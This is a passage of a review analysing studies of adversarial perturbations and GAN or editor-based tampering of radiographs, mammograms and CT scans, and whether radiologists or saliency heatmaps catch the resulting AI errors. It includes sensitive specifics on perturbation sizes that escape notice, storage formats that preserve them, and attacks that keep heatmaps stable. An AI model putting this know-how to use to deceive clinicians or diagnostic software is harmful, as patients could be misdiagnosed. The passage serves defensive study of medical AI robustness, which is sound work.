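Whether radiologists are warned also affects whether they notice fake images. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists who viewed real radiographs mixed with ones generated entirely by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before they knew the purpose of the study, only seven spotted the artificial images. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026), apparently about the same research, adds that once the radiologists knew, they judged 75% of images correctly in the GPT-4o set and 70% in a second set generated by RoentGen. These percentages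 are not directly comparable with the seven out of 17, which counts radiologists rather than images. A wholly generated radiograph also offers clues that a perturbed one does not, such as unnaturally smooth bone. Still, more than half of these radiologists missed images that they could often recognise once warned, and the readers in the perturbation study were warned from the start.

A test closer to clinical conditions would show one image at a time. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026) did this for generated images. Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience saw real and synthetic radiographs in random order, without knowing how many were synthetic, and had to label each one real or synthetic. The same procedure would work for perturbed radiographs, and requiring a choice between two labels would avoid the ambiguity in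 the scores above.

In one respect, though, the perturbation study may have made the task harder than it would be in practice. Its description doesn't mention showing the readers any predictions or heatmaps. In the 150 map-shifting pairs, a reader who saw both heatmaps could have identified many of the perturbed images from the shifted heatmap alone. In the 120 map-preserving pairs, the heatmaps would have helped much less, but a predicted probability of 2% next to a visibly collapsed lung might have raised suspicion. The study therefore tested whether the readers could see the changed pixels, but not whether they would notice that the software had gone wrong.

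Zhang, Chao and colleagues also report a single score per reader for both attacks. The two attacks change the pixels for different goals, so one may leave more visible noise than the other. Separate scores would show whether the map-preserving images were as hard to recognise as the rest.

### How large must a perturbation be to be seen?

How visible a perturbation is depends first on its limit ε. The limit is unknown for the radiographs, but a study of tissue slides tested a range of values. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained a ResNet and a vision transformer to tell three types of kidney cancer apart. They then perturbed three image tiles at 50 strengths each, from ε = 0 to ε = 0.5, once for each network. A medical doctor who didn't know the strengths classified every tile as having detectable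 noise or not. The researchers fitted a curve to these answers and put the detection threshold at 0.19 for perturbations aimed at the ResNet and 0.13 for those aimed at the transformer.

The ResNet failed at perturbation strengths far below the doctor's threshold. Its AUC for the kidney cancers fell from 0.960 to 0.919 at ε = 0.00025, to 0.749 at 0.00075 and to 0.429 at 0.0015. On a second task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, its AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.000 at ε = 0.0015. The doctor's threshold for this network was about 127 times that strength.

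The width of that gap is uncertain because the threshold comes from one doctor and three tiles. The answer "no noise detectable" also depends on the doctor's caution, since a cautious observer reports noise less often than a bold one with the same eyesight. Forcing the doctor to choose between an original and a perturbed tile, as in the radiograph study, could have revealed some sensitivity below the threshold.

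The size of the change also depends on the unit of ε. If Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the threshold of 0.19 allows each pixel to change by up to 48 grey levels out of 255, which is surprisingly large for a change that escapes notice. An ε of 0.0015 would be about 0.4 of a grey level. An image file that stores only whole grey levels would round that change away, so an attacker would need a format with finer steps, such as one with 4,096 levels, where the change would be about six levels.

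A computed comparison on another kind of image also suggests that noise becomes noticeable at a lower ε. *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?* measured the SSIM between original and attacked pictures of cell nuclei. SSIM was 0.90 at ε = 0.01, 0.67 at 0.07 and 0.42 at 0.12 under a simple one-step attack. The fitted thresholds imply that the doctor would usually have reported no noise at 0.12. The results may differ because the two studies scaled ε differently, or because the stained tissue hid noise that stands out on plainer pictures. Noise also lowers SSIM especially sharply in flat areas, where the original has no pattern for it to blend into.

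The second possibility matters for chest radiographs, which contain both fine lung markings and nearly uniform dark areas outside the body. A perturbation of one fixed size could be hidden among the lung markings but visible in the dark areas. Contrast settings would also affect how visible it is. If a workstation stretches a quarter of the brightness range over the screen's full range, a difference of two grey levels becomes a difference of eight. The description of the radiograph study doesn't mention whether the readers could adjust the contrast.

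The limit ε is only a rough guide to what a person will see, because the pattern of the noise also matters. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, compared photographs carrying a perturbation with the same photographs carrying that perturbation mirrored. Mirroring leaves the amount of noise unchanged but breaks its alignment with the picture. People found the photographs with the aligned perturbation more distorted.

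The network under attack may matter for the same reason. In the tissue study, perturbations computed for the transformer lined up with the borders of its image patches, while those for the ResNet were less spatially ordered. This could be why the doctor's threshold was lower for the transformer, but there was only one observer, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Influence without detection

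A perturbation may influence people even if they don't notice it. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this on members of the public, using photographs of everyday objects. In their main experiments, each with about 390 online participants, people looked at two perturbed versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In one experiment, for example, the researchers perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The photograph showed neither, so people might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

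Participants in this experiment chose the version that the perturbation favoured in 52% of trials when the changes were at most two grey levels, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected by guessing (p = 0.002). A neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose the favoured version in 85.3% of trials. Participants chose it more often as the limit rose from 2 to 16 grey levels, a range that includes the 8 levels used in the ADV² attack. Their average over all sizes was between 55% and 57%.

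These percentages can't be compared directly with the radiologists' scores, because nobody asked the participants which image was altered. But they show that a small study can easily miss a slight sensitivity. A reader with a true rate of 52% would identify 140 of 270 pairs on average, only five more than someone guessing. A study would need almost 5,000 pairs to demonstrate such a rate reliably.

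The perturbations did not make people mistake one object for another in ordinary viewing. Participants asked to classify a single perturbed photograph made relatively few errors, even at 16 grey levels. At 32 levels, with the image flashed briefly, the error rates of 38 participants were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with an upside-down version of the same perturbation. With unlimited time, the error rates for telling cats from dogs were 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down version. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that noise this strong may simply have covered up useful parts of the picture.

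Earlier experiments on human perception mostly used cruder changes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) includes an attack confined to a small area near the border of the photograph, sometimes only 2% of the pixels. This concentrates the change where an observer can see it, so the results provide little evidence about faint noise spread over a whole radiograph.

The experiments with photographs raise the possibility that a perturbation could push a radiologist's reading slightly in the same wrong direction as the software's. Foote and colleagues tested a pathologist on 20 tumour patches, so each answer changed the score by five percentage points, and the test could not have revealed a shift of two.

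*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* used a design that could measure such a shift. Ten radiologists diagnosed the same 720 mammography exams, and the researchers blurred each exam to a different degree for each radiologist so they could compare diagnoses of the same breasts at several levels of blur. Replacing the blur with perturbations of increasing size would show at what point, if any, the radiologists' diagnoses begin to follow the classifier's errors.

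## Can clinicians spot images in which a finding was added or removed?

Content tampering changes the evidence that a radiologist would use to overrule the software, whereas a map-preserving attack does not. If an attacker adds a tumour to a scan, the radiologist and the classifier can both interpret the image correctly and still be wrong about the patient.

The heatmap gives no warning in this case, because it correctly shows where the model is focusing. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a program that adds a requested finding to a real chest radiograph, to test what classifiers respond to. One classifier's saliency maps showed that it focused on the added finding even when it was scoring a different disease. A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist each judged 400 edited radiographs and found 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings, they saw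 the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that this kind of tampering is harder to catch than invisible noise, because with invisible noise an expert may easily notice that the software's wrong answer doesn't match the image. Their experiment covers only tampered images, so it doesn't test that claim.

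### Cancers inserted into mammograms and removed from them

Zhou and colleagues altered mammograms using generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. One generator added cancerous tissue to normal mammograms, and another made mammograms with cancer look normal.

The target was a classifier with an AUC of 0.82 on 438 real mammograms. It had correctly classified 44 of the cancers and 319 of the normal mammograms. After the removal, 42 of those cancers became "negative", and after the insertion, 209 of those normal mammograms became "positive". Overall, the fakes reversed 69.1% of these correct classifications. Removal may have worked better because the classifier was already biased towards "negative", having missed about 40% of the real cancers.

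Zhou and colleagues scored the classifier by what the fake images now appeared to show, which gave an AUC of 0.94. Against the women's actual diagnoses, the AUC would be 0.06, nearly as low as under the map-preserving attacks on chest radiographs. But the classifier had not malfunctioned here, as it told fake cancers from fake normal tissue better than it told real cancers from real normal tissue.

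Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether mammograms were real. They could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure", and did not have to make a diagnosis. They began with 100 images they knew were real, then saw 100 more real ones without being told so. They then judged 436 images, about half of them fake. For practice, they studied 100 real mammograms, each beside its fake version and an image of the difference between the two, without anyone explaining what to look for. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them fake.

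| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before practice | Fakes recognised, after practice | Real images recognised, before practice | Real images recognised, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before the practice, individual readers recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes, which is the range given in the abstract. Overall accuracy, which also counts real images, ranged from 53% to 82%. Guessing would give about 50%.

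Zhou and colleagues write that the practice helped the four more experienced readers recognise fakes with little or no loss of accuracy on real images. The table supports this for only one of them, the reader with 12 years of experience, whose overall accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The reader with 13 years caught more fakes but also called half of the real mammograms fake, up from about a third, so this reader became more suspicious but not more accurate. Average accuracy across all five readers was 64% both before and after the practice.

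Being asked to spot fakes was enough to make some readers suspect real images. When all 100 images were real, three of the five readers rejected 40% to 45% of them as fake. One of the three, who had 7 years of experience, rejected only 6% of the real images in the next session, which included fakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that readers learned what fakes looked like by seeing them, even without labels. Spending longer on each image did not ensure accuracy, since the most accurate reader took about 7 seconds per image and the least accurate took about 19.

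The readers with 13 and 14 years of experience also judged fakes at a lower resolution, 1024 × 832 pixels instead of 1728 × 1408. Before practice, their overall accuracy was 61% and 77% on the smaller images, compared with 58% and 61% on the larger ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high-resolution fakes are harder to recognise. Becker and colleagues found the reverse in *Injecting and removing suspicious features in breast imaging with CycleGAN* (2019), a pilot study with an earlier kind of GAN. Their three radiologists could not tell altered mammograms from originals at the lower of two resolutions, but reliably could at the higher one, where the artefacts were easier to see. Higher resolution can therefore make fakes easier or harder to recognise, depending on how well the generator handles fine detail. Both studies used images smaller than clinical mammograms, which had up to 4096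 × 3328 pixels in the Pittsburgh data.

### Lung cancers in CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested whether tampering leads radiologists to the wrong diagnosis. Their program cuts a small cube out of a three-dimensional chest scan, blanks its centre and has a GAN fill the gap. The GAN fills it with a nodule if trained on cancers, or with ordinary lung if trained on healthy tissue. The program then adds noise to match the scanner's and pastes the cube back.

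Three radiologists, with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any were fake. They spent about ten minutes on each. The program had inserted cancers in 30 scans, removed them from another 30, and left 20 untouched.

The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with inserted tumours. They agreed that a third of these tumours required immediate surgery or a biopsy, and more experienced radiologists judged the fake tumours to be more malignant. They missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of the scans from which it had been removed. The article's introduction gives 94%, which is closer to the rate per removed nodule. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans, so carelessness can't explain their errors on the altered ones. Only one radiologist reported anything abnormal about the images, noting some noise where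 a cancer had been removed.

A cancer detection model that had won a million-dollar competition did no better. It found cancer in all 30 scans where cancer had been added and missed it in 26 of the 30 where it had been removed.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to identify fake, real and removed nodules in 20 more scans, half of them altered. The attack still succeeded in 9 of 15 readings with inserted cancers (60%) and 13 of 15 with removed ones (87%). These percentages are rough because only three radiologists read five scans of each kind. The warning clearly helped against insertions, for which the success rate had been 99%, but there is no good evidence that it helped against removals.

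The percentages understate how badly the radiologists did on removals. They recognised 2 of 30, both by the same reader, and wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 cases where there had never been a cancer. Their average accuracy was 39%, below the roughly 43% they would have scored by never suspecting a removal. A removed tumour can leave ordinary-looking tissue anywhere in the lungs, so even a suspicious reader may have nothing specific to examine, unlike with an inserted tumour.

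Detection also depended on the quality of the forgery. Mirsky and colleagues showed the radiologist who had spotted the two removals another 20 scans, ten of them with real tumours pasted in from other patients. The pasted tumours cut through airways or had noise that didn't match the rest of the scan. The radiologist identified all ten, but also judged three of the ten authentic scans to be fake.

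### Edits by general-purpose software

Attackers no longer need to train their own networks on medical scans, as Mirsky and colleagues had to, because they can use image editors that take written instructions. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten such editors, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano-Banana, to make 60,000 fakes from chest radiographs, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. They added a disease to half of the images and removed one from the other half.

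*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, the 2026 study of four radiologists mentioned in the previous section, found that synthetic images were harder to recognise when they were made by editing a real radiograph. Two commercial models were given a written description of a finding and either drew a radiograph from the text alone or added the finding to a real, normal radiograph. The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the images drawn from text but only 34.0% of the edited ones. They mistook 7.6% of real radiographs for synthetic ones.

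The radiologists scored low on edited images partly because they were reluctant to call an image fake. In a second test, each radiologist was shown the edited images they had missed, each paired with a real radiograph of the same disease, and had to say which was artificial. They were right in 82% of these pairs. Under the signal detection model in the previous section, recognising 34.0% of fakes with 7.6% false alarms corresponds to about 76% correct in pairs. The radiologists could therefore see more than their answers to single images suggested. The pairs may have been slightly too easy, because the radiologists had already seen the real radiographs in the first test.

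Studies of entirely artificial images are less relevant to tampering, but they include far more readers. The 17 radiologists in the previous section who viewed images made by GPT-4o were in a study by Tordjman and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in 2026. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, they first assessed image quality and made diagnoses on 154 radiographs, half of them artificial, without knowing the study's purpose. Their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and artificial images, according to the urgent care journal JUCM.

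AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a larger test by Cronshaw and Williams in which 182 radiologists judged 20 artificial and 10 real images. They recognised 75.0% of the artificial images and 83.4% of the real ones.

### What warning and practice change

The table compares the main studies. Where readers judged single images, the fairest score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fake images and the share of real images that readers recognised. Readers who guess score 50% on average, regardless of how often they guess "fake" or how many of the images are fake.

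| Study | Alteration | Readers | Told to look for fakes? | Task | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Cancer features added to or removed from mammograms | 3 radiologists | Yes | Rate likelihood of cancer and of manipulation | AUC of 0.5 | Near chance at low resolution, reliable at higher resolution |
| Mirsky and colleagues, blind trial | Cancers added to or removed from CT scans | 3 radiologists | No | Diagnose | Does not apply | Misled in 99% of readings with added and 90% with removed cancers |
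| Mirsky and colleagues, open trial | Same | Same 3 | Yes | Identify fake and removed nodules | 50% | 61% accuracy for additions, 39% for removals |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cancers added to or removed from mammograms | 5 breast imaging specialists | Yes | Real, not real or unsure | About 50% | 53% to 82% before practice, 46% to 82% after |
| *Detectability and healthcare implications*, single images | Finding added to normal chest radiographs | 4 radiologists | Yes | Real or artificial | 50% | 63% balanced accuracy |
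| *Detectability and healthcare implications*, pairs | Same, only images missed before | Same 4 | Yes | Choose the artificial image | 50% | 82% |
| Tordjman and colleagues, before disclosure | Entire radiographs generated | 17 radiologists | No | Diagnose and rate quality | Does not apply | 7 of 17 noticed artificial images |
| Tordjman and colleagues, after disclosure | Same, plus a second set of chest radiographs | Same 17 | Yes | Real or artificial | 50% | 75% and 70% |
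| Cronshaw and Williams | Entire images generated | 182 radiologists | Yes | Real or artificial | 50% | 79% balanced accuracy |

Radiologists who don't expect fakes rarely report them. A warning changes this, but we can't tell from the studies by how much, because the warning always came with a new task. In Mirsky's study, radiologists first looked for cancer and then for tampering. To isolate the effect of the warning, researchers would have to give two groups the same diagnostic task and warn only one of them.

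A warning also changes how willing people are to call an image fake, which is easy to mistake for skill. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged MRI scans, half of them artificial. They accepted more than 80% of the real scans as real, but also about 80% of the artificial ones, so their accuracy was 49% and 52%.

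Familiarity with the particular kind of fake seems to matter more than years of experience in the profession. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists who had never heard of GANs judged images of blood flow in the heart. On average, they did not do significantly better than guessing, but their accuracy was about 20% higher on the second attempt. In RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, individual scores on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience. Cronshaw and Williams found no such relationship among their 182 radiologists either. This makes it less likely that years of experience explain the gap between the two readers in the 270-pair study.

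Combining several opinions can help, but only against fakes that most readers recognise. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), individual radiologists recognised 74% of artificial and 86% of real chest radiographs, and their combined vote was 96.7% accurate. Voting would reduce detection of the edited radiographs that individual readers recognised only 34.0% of the time. If three such readers made their errors independently, a majority would recognise 27% of the fakes. Flagging every image that at least one of them suspected would catch 71% of the fakes, but would also flag 21% of the real radiographs.

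### From visible edits to invisible perturbations

Little of what clinicians learn from tampered images would help them detect a map-preserving attack. Chen and colleagues asked medical experts how to recognise a forgery, and the resulting guidelines cover image texture, anatomy and the logic of the disease. They recommend looking for inconsistent noise, unnatural borders, blood vessels that break off, and lesions without the swelling or displacement they ought to cause. A perturbation of a few grey levels doesn't alter the anatomy or disease shown in the image, so it can leave traces only in the texture.

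For the same reason, the misdiagnosis results from the CT study don't apply to perturbed scans. Mirsky's radiologists missed the removed cancers because the cancers were no longer in the scans. A perturbed scan would still show the cancer, so a radiologist reading it without the software should find it as often as before. The danger comes from the software's answer, which readers didn't see in any of these studies.

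The findings on suspicion are more likely to carry over to perturbations, because they concern the readers' habits rather than the kind of fake. Radiologists who are busy with a diagnosis seldom question whether the image is genuine, and once warned, many of them reject genuine images as well. A perturbation also changes much less of the picture. The edited chest radiographs had an average SSIM of 0.61 to 0.68 with the normal radiographs from which the models had made them, and the readers still accepted two thirds of them as genuine. Smaller changes may not be harder to see, since image editors are built to produce realistic pictures, while an attacker's perturbation can leave unnatural noise. Even so, a hospital has little reason to rely on its radiologists to notice a change of two grey levels if it can't rely on them to notice an added pleural effusion.

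## Do heatmaps help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Nobody appears to have tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice the AI's errors under an attack that preserves the heatmap. A brief literature search found no study in which clinicians saw perturbed images together with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps. The two radiologists in the study by Zhang, Chao and colleagues tried to spot altered images, and Zhou and colleagues left the effect of their fake mammograms on radiologists' diagnoses to future work.

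A direct test would show clinicians the same radiographs with and without the perturbation, giving some the prediction alone and others the prediction with its heatmap. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a study outside imaging, comes close to this design. In ten cases, physicians chose an insulin dose unaided, then with the software's suggested dose, and finally with that dose and a randomly scrambled explanation. Nobody told them the explanation was faulty.

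The closest evidence on heatmaps comes from genuine images that the software got wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a flaw in its training.

### How good are the maps without an attacker?

A heatmap can expose a mistake only if it usually highlights the right place when the software is right. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) checked this for eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest radiographs, one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) ran similar tests of six methods on upper-limb radiographs, on which three radiologists had drawn boxes around fractures, implants and arthritis.

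Both groups scored location by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked abnormality, and recall is the share of the abnormality that the map highlights. The area summarises both over all thresholds for highlighting a pixel, and a perfect map scores 1. A random map scores roughly the share of the image that the abnormality covers, so scores are not comparable between rows of the table.

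| Abnormality | Weakest saliency method | Best saliency method | Average position in other patients | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 | 0.224 (XRAI) | 0.142 | 0.404 (network trained on outlines) |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 | 0.519 (XRAI) | 0.465 | 0.596 (network trained on boxes) |
| Upper limb | 0.438 | 0.590 (XRAI) | – | 0.816 (radiologists) |

The result most damaging to the saliency methods is in the fourth column, which scores a single fixed picture of where the abnormality had been in other patients. This picture is the same whatever the radiograph shows, yet for pneumonia it scored higher than seven of the eight saliency methods. A heatmap can therefore look sensible just by highlighting the part of the lung where pneumonia usually occurs, so a clinician learns little about the patient from seeing the heat in a sensible place.

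The comparison networks had an advantage because they were trained on outlines or boxes that the classifiers were not given. They are therefore a poor standard for judging an explanation, but their advantage supports Arun and colleagues' advice to use a network trained for localisation when the user wants to know the location.

Arun and colleagues also replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change until it resembles the original no more than maps of two unrelated radiographs resemble each other. Grad-CAM and two other methods passed this test on both sets of radiographs. XRAI, the best at locating abnormalities, failed on both. One likely reason is that XRAI takes its segments from the image itself, so even an untrained network's map would follow the patient's anatomy. XRAI passed in the upper-limb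 study, so this weakness may depend on the images or the network.

Retraining also changed the maps. When Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice, the two networks' SmoothGrad maps had an average SSIM of 0.18 for pneumothorax and 0.27 for pneumonia. XRAI maps were much more similar, at 0.64 and 0.84. Under the map-preserving attack on chest radiographs, SmoothGrad maps kept an SSIM of 0.83 to 0.87. The networks and images differed, so the comparison is rough, but SmoothGrad maps seem to change far more when a developer retrains the classifier than when an attacker reverses its answers. As Arun and colleagues acknowledge, two good networks may legitimately rely on different evidence, but a radiologist who has learned what a normal map looks like in one version of the software may have to learn again after an update.

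Venkatesh and colleagues found that no saliency method they tested met all four of their criteria: locating abnormalities, agreement between retrained networks, agreement between network designs, and dependence on the trained weights. Some later maps locate abnormalities much better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps had an average intersection over union of 0.72 with radiologists' tumour outlines, and the hottest point matched the tumour in 91% of cases.

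A misplaced hot spot can come from a fault in the classifier or an error in the saliency method, and a clinician at a workstation can't tell which. If saliency errors are common, a clinician who rejects every finding with an odd map will also reject correct ones.

### What clinicians do when the software is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes.

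Each participant first diagnosed two patients without AI predictions, and average accuracy was 73.0%. They then diagnosed six patients with AI predictions shown, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

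| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the heatmaps could have helped somewhat without the trial showing it. The width of the interval implies that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit was about 7 points, well over half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The heatmaps clearly did not undo the harm, since participants who saw them still did significantly worse than with no software.

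The heatmaps in this trial contained visible signs of bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age, so its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. In one example, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

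A map-preserving attack removes that kind of warning, so it is a harder case for clinicians than the biased models were. However, most of the participants were probably less practised at reading radiographs than radiologists, who would have a better chance of overruling the software from the image alone.

Radiologists do not seem to use heatmaps much better, though. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with the help of software. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers had drawn these explanations by hand, so poor saliency methods can't explain the result. The review also cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention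 to saliency explanations when the software's advice was unsafe.

The review covers 51 studies published up to November 2025, almost half of them in 2025, with 861 clinicians in total. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, which is an improvement only if the software is trustworthy. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, found a positive association in four of seven imaging studies.

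Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, but this figure overstates what the explanations contributed. In one of the 23, neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but only a further 0.8 points, to 88.5%, with the map. That last increase, about seven more correct answers out of 875, was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

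Only six of the 51 studies directly measured whether explanations protect clinicians from the software's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Neither of the studies that found protection relied on ordinary heatmaps. One showed ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar earlier cases. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted region, but with so few participants this remains a hypothesis.

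In one of the two negative studies, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using software that gave increasingly detailed explanations. They were less accurate with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest version of the software. In the other, ten clinicians agreed with the software 86% of the time. The review gives this figure for deliberately misclassified cases in one passage and for predictions in general in another. Agreement that high would be alarming for misclassified cases, but unremarkable for predictions in general if the software was usually right.

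These were mostly experiments, and clinicians may behave differently at work. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while routinely reading chest radiographs for COVID-19, they did not change their diagnoses. Physicians who ignore a classifier don't benefit from it, but an attack on it wouldn't mislead them either.

### Where heatmaps have helped

The best argument for heatmaps is that they show readers where to look. A small nodule in a CT scan is easy to overlook, but a radiologist who knows where the software found it can check the spot in seconds. In the lung CT study, three radiologists assessed 912 images without Grad-CAM and then with it. With Grad-CAM, they read about 25% faster and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which is about one error for every 33 made without it.

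The radiologists always assessed the images without the maps first, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the images a second time. To separate the two effects, half of the radiologists would have to start with the maps. The maps were also accurate for nearly all tumours, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when they are misleading.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports another benefit, but the researchers included only cases in which the software's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded clinicians to agree with it would improve their accuracy. The results for the standard model in Jabbour's trial have a similar limitation. Accuracy improved by 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 without them, but even if the extra 1.5 points are real, clinicians could simply have been more willing to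 follow good advice.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* provides better evidence of error detection. Researchers interviewed radiologists about software that stages cancer, or grades how far it has spread. One type of explanation let the radiologists check individual lesions and find local mistakes. Their confidence in the software rose when the explanation matched what they saw and fell when it exposed an error, as it should. The explanation was less useful for judging how the software had arrived at the stage, because the overall classification could be wrong even if each lesion was correct.

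In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the software named the features of a skin lesion that supported its diagnosis. Clinicians who had reached the same diagnosis trusted the software slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs, but the correlation was only 0.087.

Heatmaps can also reveal shortcuts. The biased model's maps, for example, highlighted bones instead of lungs. A developer looking through hundreds of these maps would soon notice the pattern, but a clinician, who sees one patient at a time, may assume the software has found something meaningful in the bones.

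### Two attacked radiographs

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that a manipulated radiograph that still looks clinically plausible could cause a missed detection or an inappropriate alert. Suppose that the missed detection is the atelectasis case from the earlier sections, and that the inappropriate alert raises a healthy patient's probability from 3% to 90%. Some software may draw a heatmap for every finding, and some only for findings above its reporting threshold. The clinician would then see one of the following:

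| | Missed finding, all maps shown | Missed finding, map only above the threshold | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiograph | Collapsed lung visible | Collapsed lung visible | Normal lungs |
| Probability | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| Heatmap | Over the collapse | None | Wherever it was before, for example over the lower lung |
| Possible clue | Hot spot beside a low probability | Only the radiograph | Nothing abnormal under the hot spot |

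A radiologist can still find the collapse on the image if the software misses it. The danger is greater if the radiologist sees the software's answer first, if the collapse is subtle, or if the hospital uses the software to decide which radiographs are read soonest. If the software sets the reading order, the attacked radiograph could wait for hours before anyone sees it, whatever the heatmap looks like.

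If the software shows all its maps, the atelectasis map may even help a clinician notice the error, because it still highlights the collapsed lobe. The clinician might wonder why that lobe is highlighted when the predicted probability of atelectasis is only 2%. But after rescaling, even a healthy patient's map has a red area, so the highlighting is a useful clue only if healthy patients' maps usually look different.

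Suppose the software clears 1,000 radiographs, 999 from healthy patients and one that shows a collapsed lung but has been attacked. Suppose also that the attacked radiograph's heatmap has a 90% chance of showing a hot spot in a plausible place. If half of the healthy patients' heatmaps also show one, a clinician who rechecked every radiograph with such a hot spot would recheck about 500 to have a 90% chance of finding the attacked one. If only 5% of the healthy patients' heatmaps do, the clinician would recheck about 51. A developer could measure how often healthy patients' heatmaps show these hot spots by using ordinary radiographs, without running an attack.

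If the software hides the heatmap below the threshold, an attacker gains nothing by keeping it stable, and an ordinary attack on the prediction would work just as well.

In the **false alarm**, the software would show the map under either policy because the probability is well above any likely threshold. The attack preserves the healthy patient's original map. The alarm will look reasonable if that map's hottest area happened to be over the lower lung, but absurd if it was over a shoulder or a text marker. In the latter case, the attacker would do better to choose a new map, as ADV² did on photographs. The tests on chest radiographs did not do this.

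A heatmap at least gives the clinician a particular place to check, which should be enough for some findings. A large pleural effusion is hard to miss, so a radiologist who sees none in the highlighted area can reject the alarm with confidence. But failing to see faint atelectasis or early consolidation doesn't prove that it is absent, particularly when the software reports 90% confidence.

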